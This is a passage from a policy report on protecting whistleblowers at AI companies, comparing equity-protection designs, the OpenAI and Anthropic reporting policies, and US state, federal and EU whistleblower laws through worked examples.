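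| Who decides a dispute | Court or arbitrator | Court or arbitrator | Court or arbitrator, while vesting continues | Court or arbitrator |
| Share sale | Agent sells and keeps the cash | Trustee sells and pays the employee | Employee sells, if the company lets her | Reserve covers the lost sale after the ruling |
| Merger | Agent holds whatever the buyer pays | Trustee holds or passes on whatever the buyer pays | Buyer must honor the schedule | Buyer must maintain the reserve |
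| Insolvency | Shares probably worthless | Shares probably worthless | Shares probably worthless | Depends on whether creditors can reach the cash |

### Ruth's equity over twenty months

Suppose Ruth reports a danger in month 0, when she holds 20,000 vested and 15,000 unvested units. The company decides that her report broke her confidentiality agreement. It dismisses her for cause in month 2 and claims the right to take all her equity. In month 6 it holds a share sale at $120 a unit, in which each holder may sell a fifth of their vested units. An arbitrator rules in month 20.

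The table shows what Ruth holds at each date, before tax, if the price never changes and the company follows each design's terms. For the trustee and continued-vesting columns, we assume the company cannot take vested equity even from a reporter who loses her case.

| | No protection | Escrow | Trustee | Continued vesting | Cash reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0: report | 20,000 vested, 15,000 unvested | Same | Same, in the trustee's name | Same | Same |
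| Month 2: dismissal | A legal claim | A claim to 35,000 units held by the agent | 20,000 vested | 20,000 vested, 15,000 still vesting | A legal claim backed by the reserve |
| Month 6: share sale | A legal claim | A claim to 31,000 units and $480,000 held by the agent | 16,000 vested, $480,000 in cash | 20,000 vested, 10,000 still vesting, $600,000 in cash | A legal claim backed by the reserve |
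| Month 20: Ruth wins | Up to $4.2 million in damages | 31,000 units, $480,000 | 16,000 units, $480,000, up to $1.8 million in damages | 30,000 units, $600,000 | $4.2 million |
| Month 20: Ruth loses | Nothing | Nothing | 16,000 units, $480,000 | 15,000 units, $600,000, if she must return what vested after her dismissal | Nothing |

If Ruth wins, she can end up with $4.2 million under any of the designs, and perhaps without one. The designs differ more in how much she can spend before the ruling. Escrow keeps her units safe but leaves her with no money for rent or a lawyer for eighteen months, unless the agreement lets the agent pay her some of the sale proceeds. Accelerated vesting is the most generous design, since she would own all 35,000 units in month 2 and could sell 7,000 of them for $840,000 in month 6. But if she lost, the company would have to get 15,000 units back from her.

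The designs would also produce different results if the share price changed. If the price tripled before the ruling, a reserve funded at $120 a unit would cover only a third of what Ruth had lost. If the company failed, she would be much better off with the reserve than with the units, provided the company's creditors could not take the cash.

The continued-vesting column is also accurate only if the company keeps its promise. If it refuses to recognize Ruth's units, her outcome is the one in the first column until someone forces the company to comply. An escrow agent or trustee who already holds the shares can deliver them without the company's cooperation.

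### Temporary protection for miners and Exxon employees

The closest tested parallel to continued vesting is preliminary reinstatement, an order that gives a dismissed worker her job back before the final decision in her case. It has worked quickly for some miners but badly for two Exxon Mobil employees.

Under federal mine-safety law, a miner who complains of retaliation gets his job back temporarily unless the complaint is frivolous. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Crimson Oak Grove Resources, LLC* concerns John Collins, who had worked at an Alabama coal mine for 19 years. He told his supervisor that he was not comfortable lifting a heavy load with a particular loader, but did it anyway because he feared for his job. The loader tipped forward, the load slid off, and the rear of the machine crashed to the ground, injuring his back. The company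 fired him for operating the loader dangerously.

Collins complained on 27 July 2023, and a judge ordered his reinstatement 53 days later. The judge was not allowed to weigh the conflicting evidence about whether the loader was safe. The commission upheld the order, citing an appeals court's view that Congress wanted employers to bear more of the risk of a mistaken decision at this stage.

A reinstated worker can be paid without going back to work. In another case, a miner named Gray and his employer agreed to "economic" reinstatement, so he stayed away from the mine, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. Continued vesting would similarly preserve part of an employee's pay without returning her to a team that no longer trusts her. After an investigation, the Secretary of Labor found that nobody had violated Gray's rights. An appeals court then ruled that his reinstatement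 did not have to continue while he pursued his own claim, according to Justia's *N. Fork Coal Corp. v. Fed. Mine Safety & Health Review Comm'n* (2012). A contract could likewise end continued vesting once an independent investigator finds no retaliation.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report securities fraud, looks just as strong on paper. OSHA handles these complaints, and its *Issuance of findings and preliminary orders* gives it 60 days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer retaliated. If there is, OSHA can order immediate reinstatement. Under a related OSHA rule, an employer that objects can get the reinstatement suspended only in exceptional circumstances.

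Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch told Exxon internally that they thought it had overestimated the value of its oil and gas production by about $20 billion. Exxon later fired them, and they complained in February 2021. According to the Third Circuit's *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024), they won a reinstatement order almost 20 months later, in October 2022, but Exxon refused to obey it. A federal district court held that it had no power to enforce the order because it was preliminary. Other district courts had reached the same conclusion, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *New Jersey federal district court judge concludes it lacks subject matter jurisdiction*. The appeal did not settle the question, because by then Gulden and Burch had taken their claim to court and the order had lapsed.

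The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might leave AI employees with the same problem. Congress Docket describes the Act's complaint procedure as modeled on the one for aviation whistleblowers, which Sarbanes-Oxley also uses. A contract can avoid the problem by naming an arbitrator who must make an interim decision within, say, 60 days, and by placing the shares with a third party before any dispute.

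A legislature could also require escrow, but it would have to give the company a fair process. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld temporary reinstatement for transport workers without a full hearing beforehand, as long as the employer received notice of the allegations and the main evidence and had a chance to respond. Lawmakers could require the same steps before a dismissed employee's equity is ordered into escrow.

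### Tax on equity held in trust

An employee would ideally keep her equity where neither the company nor its creditors could reach it. Groom Law Group (2022) explains that putting deferred pay there has bad consequences under tax law and ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. Companies therefore mostly use "rabbi trusts", named after the first one the tax authorities approved, which a synagogue set up for its rabbi.

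In a rabbi trust, the company generally gives up the right to use the assets for anything except paying employees, but its creditors can claim them if it becomes insolvent. In return, the employee owes no tax until the trust pays her. ThinkAdvisor's *What is a rabbi trust* (2024) notes that the trust protects her against a company that is unwilling to pay, which is the danger a whistleblower faces. It does not protect her against insolvency, even if she had validly requested her money and payment was already overdue when the company went bankrupt.

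A "secular trust" keeps the assets from creditors, but the employee owes tax earlier. She is taxed on vested assets when the company contributes them and on unvested assets when they vest, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What are the tax consequences to an employee* (2017). Suppose a secular trust receives shares for Ruth's 20,000 vested units and she pays tax at 40%. She would owe $960,000, twice what she could raise in the month-6 sale. The company could hold back 8,000 shares to pay the tax, but that would leave her with only 12,000.

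A company cannot get the benefits of both trusts by having a rabbi trust pass its assets to a secular trust when the company gets into financial trouble. ThinkAdvisor's *What is the impact of Section 409A(b) on a “rabbi” trust?* (2024) explains that the tax code prohibits this arrangement.

A rabbi trust seems the better choice for equity. If the company becomes insolvent, its shares will probably be worthless whoever holds them, so Ruth loses little by letting creditors claim them. She could lose more with a cash reserve, because creditors could take money that would otherwise have gone to her. Thompson Coburn (2020) explains that an employee owes tax immediately when a company sets assets aside for her exclusive benefit. A reserve that creditors cannot reach might avoid this if it covers all employees and pays only after a ruling, but a company would need a tax lawyer's opinion before relying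 on that.

### Consent, cost and the trustee's independence

An employee cannot set up these arrangements alone, because a private company can usually block a transfer. OpenAI, for example, has controlled even gifts of equity. According to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, the company ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022. After the SoftBank sale in 2024, it told employees to expect another round, then put that round on hold indefinitely. A company is unlikely to become more cooperative after an employee has reported it, so it has to consent when it grants the equity.

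Escrow costs little, because the company pays an agent only when there is a dispute. A permanent trustee costs more, because it has to keep records for every employee, every year. A cash reserve also ties up money, and covering ten people with Ruth's holdings takes $42 million. If the reserve earns 4% and the company could earn 8% elsewhere, the reserve costs about $1.7 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

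A permanent trustee could also become very powerful. A single trustee voting all the shares that Anthropic's employees held at its public offering would have been one of the company's most important shareholders. Requiring the trustee to follow each employee's instructions would prevent that. The company should not be able to replace the trustee at will, for the same reasons that apply to the Guardian in the model clause.

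Even an independent trustee would have a conflict of interest in a case like Ruth's. It would owe duties both to her and to colleagues whose shares lost value because of her report. The trust should therefore leave disputes to an arbitrator whom neither the company nor the trustee chooses alone.

### Reports timed to trigger vesting

If Ruth knew a layoff was coming, continued or accelerated vesting might tempt her to report a minor problem before it to keep her $1.8 million in unvested equity. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, an employer can recover at most $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint, which would hardly deter her.

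Collins's case shows how a lenient test can help someone who was already in trouble. In a dissent, Commissioner Althen pointed out that Collins had damaged a pump in March 2023 and a loader in April, and had accepted a 35-day suspension. An arbitrator had upheld his dismissal before he filed his complaint. This doesn't prove that his safety concern was insincere, and he had raised it before the accident. But an AI company in the same position could owe an employee a fortune rather than a few months' wages.

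The company could refuse to protect reports that an employee makes after it has begun investigating her. But it could then open an investigation into anyone it suspected of preparing a report. Letting people continue vesting after they resign would have allowed Coxon to keep his Anthropic grant. It would also increase the temptation to report a concern just to keep equity, because anyone about to leave for another job could keep vesting by filing a report first.

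A better answer is to combine continued vesting with escrow. Ruth would keep her 20,000 vested units and could sell 4,000 of them for $480,000 in month 6. Units that vested after her dismissal would go to an escrow agent, which would also sell a fifth of those it held at the time of the same sale. If she won in month 20, the agent would give her 14,000 units and $120,000. If an arbitrator found in month 4 that her claim was baseless, vesting would stop and the agent would return the single installment it held, worth $300,000.

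Someone who timed a report to save her unvested equity would then gain nothing unless she won her case. Tax on the escrowed units would probably not be due until the ruling, because the reporter could still lose them before then. An honest reporter would have to wait until month 20 for $1.8 million of her equity, but she could pay her lawyer in the meantime.

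## Judging a company's whistleblower policy

Without escrow or irrevocable vesting, most employees have to rely on their company's whistleblower policy, which explains how to report a problem and promises not to punish anyone for doing so. How much protection the policy offers often depends on a definition several pages away from that promise.

### How to read a policy

A good test is to write down one report that an employee might really make and follow it through the text. Suppose Karim finds that a new model gives effective help with cyberattacks. Executives have seen the test results and plan to release the model next month anyway. He should look for answers to eight questions:

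1. Does the policy cover dangers that break no law, and breaches of the company's own safety framework?
2. Who may report? Are former employees, contractors and outside testers included?
3. Can he report anonymously, and who runs the system?
4. Who investigates, and could that person have approved the decision he is complaining about?
5. Can he reach the board himself, or does someone else decide whether to pass his report on?
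6. When must the company reply, and do the deadlines apply to his kind of report?
7. Whom may he tell outside the company, and may he give them confidential information?
8. Does the definition of retaliation name canceled equity, halted vesting and exclusion from share sales?

He should also check whether the company writes that it "will" do something, which is a promise, or only that it "may" or "aims to" do it, which leaves it free not to. If the policy doesn't address a question, he should assume that it gives him no protection on that point.

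### Karim's report under OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2026) issued its current Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. Karim's report would clearly qualify as an "AI Safety Concern", defined as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Karim could report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify him.

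The process after a report is less reassuring. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. But it sets no deadline for safety concerns, and it states that reviewing them is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team, which runs the review, would tell Karim when it had finished, which might be after the model's release.

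The review is also meant only to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. In Karim's case the executives have already seen the test results, so Compliance could conclude that the release is a business decision with "appropriate stakeholder involvement" and take no further action. It could also pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives Karim no way to insist on this or to appeal.

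Karim might do better to report the problem as misconduct. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, and reports of misconduct get an investigator and deadlines. If he has evidence that someone knowingly skipped a required test, he should say so in the first line of his report.

He may also go to a regulator, Congress or the California attorney general without telling OpenAI. The policy gives no similar protection for talking to a journalist or an outside evaluator, although a European appendix describes limited circumstances in which EU law may protect public disclosure.

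OpenAI defines retaliation as "any adverse action" taken because of a report, which is broad enough to include canceling equity. But its examples are dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and isolation, with no mention of equity or share sales. The definition also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so the company could defend a smaller equity grant next year as a judgment of Karim's work.

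Former employees have a bigger problem because the policy applies to people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it. Only the European appendix extends it to former employees and shareholders, where EU law requires that. If OpenAI excluded two former employees from a tender offer because of their reports, one in Dublin might be able to cite the policy, but one in San Francisco could not.

### Five companies compared

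Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for testing and safeguarding increasingly capable models. The Anthropic column below is based mostly on AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). "Not described" means AIWI does not mention the point, though Anthropic's policy may address it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
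|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | 12 January 2026 | Published December 2025 | Unpublished as of January 2026 |
| Scope | Law, company policy, safety risks, breaches of its framework | Breaches of the RSP; other policies, unpublished in December 2025, cover the rest | Unpublished |
| Who may report | Employees, contractors, interns; former employees only under the EU appendix | Employees and directors; apparently also research partners and evaluators | xAI: employees only; others unpublished |
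| Anonymity | Yes | Yes, through an outside provider's system | Unpublished |
| Who handles a safety report | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Unpublished |
| Route to the board | Compliance may refer a concern | Not described | Unpublished |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, not for safety concerns | Not described | Unpublished |
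| Outside disclosure | Public authorities | Some protection, according to Anthropic's answers to a 2025 survey | Unpublished |
| Retaliation names equity or share sales | No | Not described | Unpublished |

xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since every company's policy applies mainly to its own people. The unpublished policies could be better than OpenAI's, but a recruit has no way of knowing. She can ask for the policy together with her offer letter.

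### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies

OpenAI first published its whistleblower policy in October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit agreements. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) sent employees to their manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. AIWI objected that the legal team's first duty is to protect the company. The 2026 version gives the central role to Compliance instead and is thirteen pages long, up from three.

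AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI considers the new deadlines a major improvement, but they would help someone like Karim less than they seem to, because they apply only to misconduct.

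Anthropic stopped putting non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements in mid-2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones, according to AIWI. It had still not published a whistleblower policy when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) appeared in November 2025, but it published its RSP policy a month later. AIWI describes it as the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That may be too generous, since California had passed a law on internal safety reporting three months before Anthropic published.

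The Information headlined its comparison "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy". The headline is fair on scope. An Anthropic employee who wants to report a danger outside the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has to rely on other policies, and Anthropic writes the RSP, so it can change what counts as a breach. But Anthropic has promised to check that it follows its whistleblower policy, through monitoring and internal and external reviews, and OpenAI's policy has no equivalent commitment.

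### The campaign for publication, and the grades

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies. More than 35 people and organizations signed, including Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that these policies contain procedures rather than trade secrets, and that companies such as ASML and Heineken already publish theirs. OpenAI's policy supports the first point, since a competitor would learn nothing from it about how to build a model. A company might promise less if it expects outsiders to hold it to its words, but its employees would at least know what it had promised.

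AIWI grades companies on transparency alone. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing a full policy and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how well the policy works. AIWI puts only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. It warns that a company could score well for publishing a bad policy.

The Future of Life Institute grades whether a company has ruled out using secrecy and non-disparagement agreements to block safety whistleblowing, which is closer to an employee's interests. AIWI reports scores of 10 out of 10 for Anthropic, 7 for OpenAI and Google, and 0 for Meta and xAI. A zero means that the company has disclosed no such protection, but it isn't evidence that the company silences people. An employee can't learn from either grade whether her equity is safe.

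### Surveys of AI employees

There is little good evidence on whether AI employees know or trust their companies' policies. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and concluded that a "large share" did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, how it found them, or what the share was.

AIWI also quotes an anonymous survey of insiders, again without numbers. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. Gantt mentions a 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they worried about their employers' approach to AI, but someone can have that worry and still trust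 the reporting channel.

These accounts show that some employees distrust the system, but not how many. AIWI probably hears more than its share of complaints, while the most frightened employees may not answer anyone's questions. A company could find out by having an outside firm survey all its staff, provided it published the response rate. If 300 of 1,000 employees answer and 180 say they would use the channel, the reported figure is 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on how the other 700 would have answered.

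### Whether the company has to keep its promise

According to AIWI, an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them at any time for any lawful reason, and their contracts usually preserve that power. Courts have sometimes enforced promises in employee handbooks, but a clear disclaimer normally prevents this. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that makes its promise binding beyond what the law already requires.

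OpenAI can also rewrite the policy. The January 2026 revision mostly helped employees, but nothing in the main text prevents a later one from hurting them. California courts generally let an employer end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as the employer does not take away vested benefits. Anyone who makes a report should therefore keep a dated copy of the policy, if the company's rules on documents allow it.

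A company that intends to keep its promise can fix both problems by adding a sentence to each grant agreement. The sentence would make the non-retaliation policy, as it stood on the grant date, part of the contract and allow later changes only in the employee's favor. The model clause would protect equity better, but a company that refuses it might still accept this sentence.

Even an unenforceable promise has some value. A manager who wants to punish a whistleblower may have to explain to HR why the policy does not apply, and journalists can quote the policy if the company breaks it. How much this helps depends on how much the company cares about its reputation.

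### The October 2026 firings under OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has kept its promise. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person on the messaging app Signal. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

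OpenAI's policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. METR is not a public authority, so the promise about external reports would not have covered Korbak's conversations with it, even if they were part of his job. The promise would have covered his internal warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. He believes those warnings were the real reason for his dismissal.

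The facts of Wang's case are different. She said that she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by Financial Express that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, her dismissal is hard to reconcile with that statement. But OpenAI disputes that her account is complete, and it has not published its evidence.

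The policy doesn't assign anyone outside OpenAI to settle such a dispute. An independent investigator could examine the messages and publish a finding without revealing the secrets in them. OpenAI's remaining employees would learn more from that finding than from either side's statements.

### A record that would show a policy works

The most useful evidence would be what happened to people who used the policy. AIWI suggests that companies publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. It cites a 2024 study that found 54% of 70 Dutch companies published some whistleblowing statistics. Among AI companies, Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how much employees use Anthropic's reporting system.

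The number of reports means little by itself. A company with no reports may have no problems, or its employees may be afraid to report them. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines.

Departures are more informative. Suppose 20 employees make reports under their own names in a year when 10% of comparable staff leave. If the 20 left at the same rate, about two would leave, and there would be only about a 1% chance of six or more leaving. Six departures would therefore be hard to explain by chance. They wouldn't prove retaliation, since people who report problems may already be unhappy, but they would justify examining each case.

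The company should also report how many of these people lost unvested equity and how many it left out of a share sale. If only a few people raise concerns each year, these figures could identify someone, so an outside auditor could check the individual cases and publish totals covering several years.

### The case for internal handling and trade-secret limits

OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best handled in ordinary discussions, because evaluating them requires a lot of context. That is often true. If Karim has misconfigured his test, a colleague might find the mistake in an afternoon, while a regulator could take months. The argument is much weaker when leaders have knowingly accepted the danger, because further internal discussion sends the concern back to the same leaders.

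Internal reporting also carries risks for the employee. AIWI says 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This does not show that internal reports are especially dangerous, because about three quarters of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had also reported internally first. But going confidentially to a regulator has a real advantage, because an employer can hardly retaliate over a report it does not know about.

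The case for protecting trade secrets is strongest for technical designs, which a company cannot make secret again once they leak. OpenAI cites national security as a reason to forbid employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems in the autumn of 2026, it told employees to share information with them but excluded some categories, including model architectures.

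This reasoning does not justify hiding a whistleblower policy or keeping a dangerous test result from a regulator. Yet The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The objection has some force against a law that protects leaks to the press, but much less against one that protects only confidential reports to officials, which OpenAI's own policy already allows.

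Outside evaluators fall somewhere between the press and a regulator. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

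That is a reasonable way to protect secrets without letting the company hide a bad result. But the terms thezvi quotes cover what Apollo can publish. An employee deciding how frankly to answer Apollo's questions also needs to know that OpenAI will not fire her or take her equity for her answers.

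## What whistleblower laws protect, and whether they reach equity

A whistleblower law can protect employees even if their company has promised them nothing. But the United States has no general federal law for private-sector whistleblowers, so protection for an AI company's employee depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. The table compares the main laws in force with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the leading federal bill. None of them mentions equity, which leaves courts to decide whether canceling an equity grant is retaliation and how much the grant was worth.

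| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | Whom they may tell | Belief required | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breach of any law | Public authorities, managers, colleagues able to act | Reasonable | Damages, civil penalty |
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable | Injunction, legal fees |
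| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breach of any law, substantial and specific danger | Public bodies, supervisors | Reasonable | Reinstatement, lost pay and benefits |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breach of law, substantial and specific danger | Public authorities, managers | Good faith | Reinstatement, back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders | Breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Reasonable | Compensation under national law |
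| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breach of federal law, unanswered danger, security lapse | Public authorities, Congress, managers | Reasonable | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California's narrow law and the broader one beside it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors. An employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities qualifies, but an engineer who comes across the test results while repairing a server probably does not.

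An employee who reports a danger must reasonably believe that it results from a "catastrophic risk". Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The draft that LawAI analyzed had set it at more than 100 people. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

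This list could exclude Karim's report that a new model gives people effective help with cyberattacks. The list covers a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals would direct the attacks themselves, Karim's warning may not qualify, however many people they could harm.

Karim might do better to report a breach of the law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If Karim reasonably believes that his company skipped a test its framework requires, he can report the breach without estimating how many people could die. Because SB 53 makes the breach illegal, employees outside the narrow group its own whistleblower section covers can report it under section 1102.5,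 which protects reports of any lawbreaking to the authorities or within the company.

Under both California laws, a whistleblower must show that his report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. SB 53 also lets him ask for an early injunction, which could be worth more than damages if the company is about to cancel his units or hold a share sale without him.

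The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines for safety concerns, so if Karim's report meets SB 53's test, he could get monthly updates that the policy does not provide.

### Danger tests in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets safety duties for frontier developers but leaves whistleblower protection to section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. Section 740 protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the conduct is illegal. She must normally try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, but there are exceptions, including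 for imminent and serious danger.

Karim would be better protected in New York than in California, because he would not have to show a catastrophe or a breach of law. New York courts can also award lost "wages, benefits and other remuneration", which seems broad enough to include equity.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking. Illinois is also an exception, because its general whistleblower statute includes a danger test. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, but employees can rely on the general statute regardless of what SB 315 adds. Few employees can use either state's danger test, though, because most people who build frontier models work in California.

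### Europe's breach test and its three-month deadline

The EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects only reports of breaches, so a report of danger must be tied to one. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious threats to public health and safety. A developer that knowingly ignores such a threat may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report it on that basis.

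The Directive also specifies when an employee may conclude that other processes have failed, which the 2024 Right to Warn letter left open. She may go public if she has reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may do so sooner if the danger to the public is imminent, or if the authorities would probably retaliate or fail to act. Revealing a trade secret can be lawful if it is necessary to expose the breach.

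Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another justification. The Directive's open-ended list of retaliation includes financial loss and loss of income. It does not mention equity, but a former employee excluded from a tender offer could make a good case that those terms cover her loss. If she holds shares, she could also claim protection as a shareholder. Each member state applies the Directive through its own law, so it does little for employees in the United States.

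### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

American securities law already protects some AI employees who report fraud. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects internal reports of securities fraud at companies with registered shares. OpenAI's employees do not yet have that protection. But the Dodd-Frank Act lets employees of private companies sue for double back pay if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a securities violation to the SEC.

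The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them if they discussed the matter outside the company without its lawyers' approval. The SEC treated the wording itself as a violation, though it knew of nobody whom the warning had kept from reporting.

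That makes the rule unusually well suited to a threat like OpenAI's, which may have worked without the company ever carrying it out. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up any whistleblower award. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of cases in fiscal year 2024, including one in which J.P. Morgan Securities paid an $18 million penalty. That case concerned agreements with the firm's clients, so it is a poor guide to what an employer would pay.

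In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule and fine it for every improper agreement. They alleged that the company had made employees waive whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes OpenAI's claim that it has since corrected the agreements.

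No SEC penalty or settlement over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so OpenAI's employees cannot tell whether the agency is still looking into the complaint, has dropped it, or never opened a case.

Even a successful case would have done little for someone whose equity was at risk. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and an employee cannot use it to recover her units. The rule also protects only communications about securities violations. If OpenAI had told investors the truth about a dangerous model, the rule would not protect an employee's warning about that model.

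The rule's approach is still valuable because even unenforceable agreements keep people quiet. A Government Accountability Office report cited by Sayidali and colleagues found this in March 2026. A law that only voids such terms therefore helps employees who consult a lawyer more than those who believe what they signed. Penalizing the company for using the terms gives it a reason to remove them.

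### The danger test in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide. They could report to federal or state regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, or people within the company who supervise them or can deal with the problem. The House companion, H.R. 3460, uses the same wording for the protections, procedure and remedies.

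The bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It also covers "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law and a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger, whether to national security or to the public's health or safety. California's SB 53 is a state law, so an employee who reported a breach of it would have to show that the breach also involved such a danger.

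Courts have interpreted similar words in cases brought by federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and ruled that some of her warnings qualified. She later got her job back.

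Karim's report would do well on all these points, because tests have already shown the capability, the release is a month away, and a cyberattack could do great damage. A researcher who fears that some future model will escape human control would find the test much harder to pass, since Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative harms.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" may also exclude an employee who reports a danger the morning she discovers it, because the company has had no time to respond. Karim can point to a failure because his executives know about the danger and plan to release the model anyway. The bill protects reports of conduct that an employee reasonably believes to be a violation, but a company could argue that the early reporter described a hazard rather than conduct. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

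The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so if Karim's report contains trade secrets and describes a danger that breaks no law, his company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. The bill overrides contracts that waive its protections, but trade-secret law applies even without a contract. Adding a sentence to extend this immunity to reports of danger would help people like Karim more than most of the other changes under discussion.

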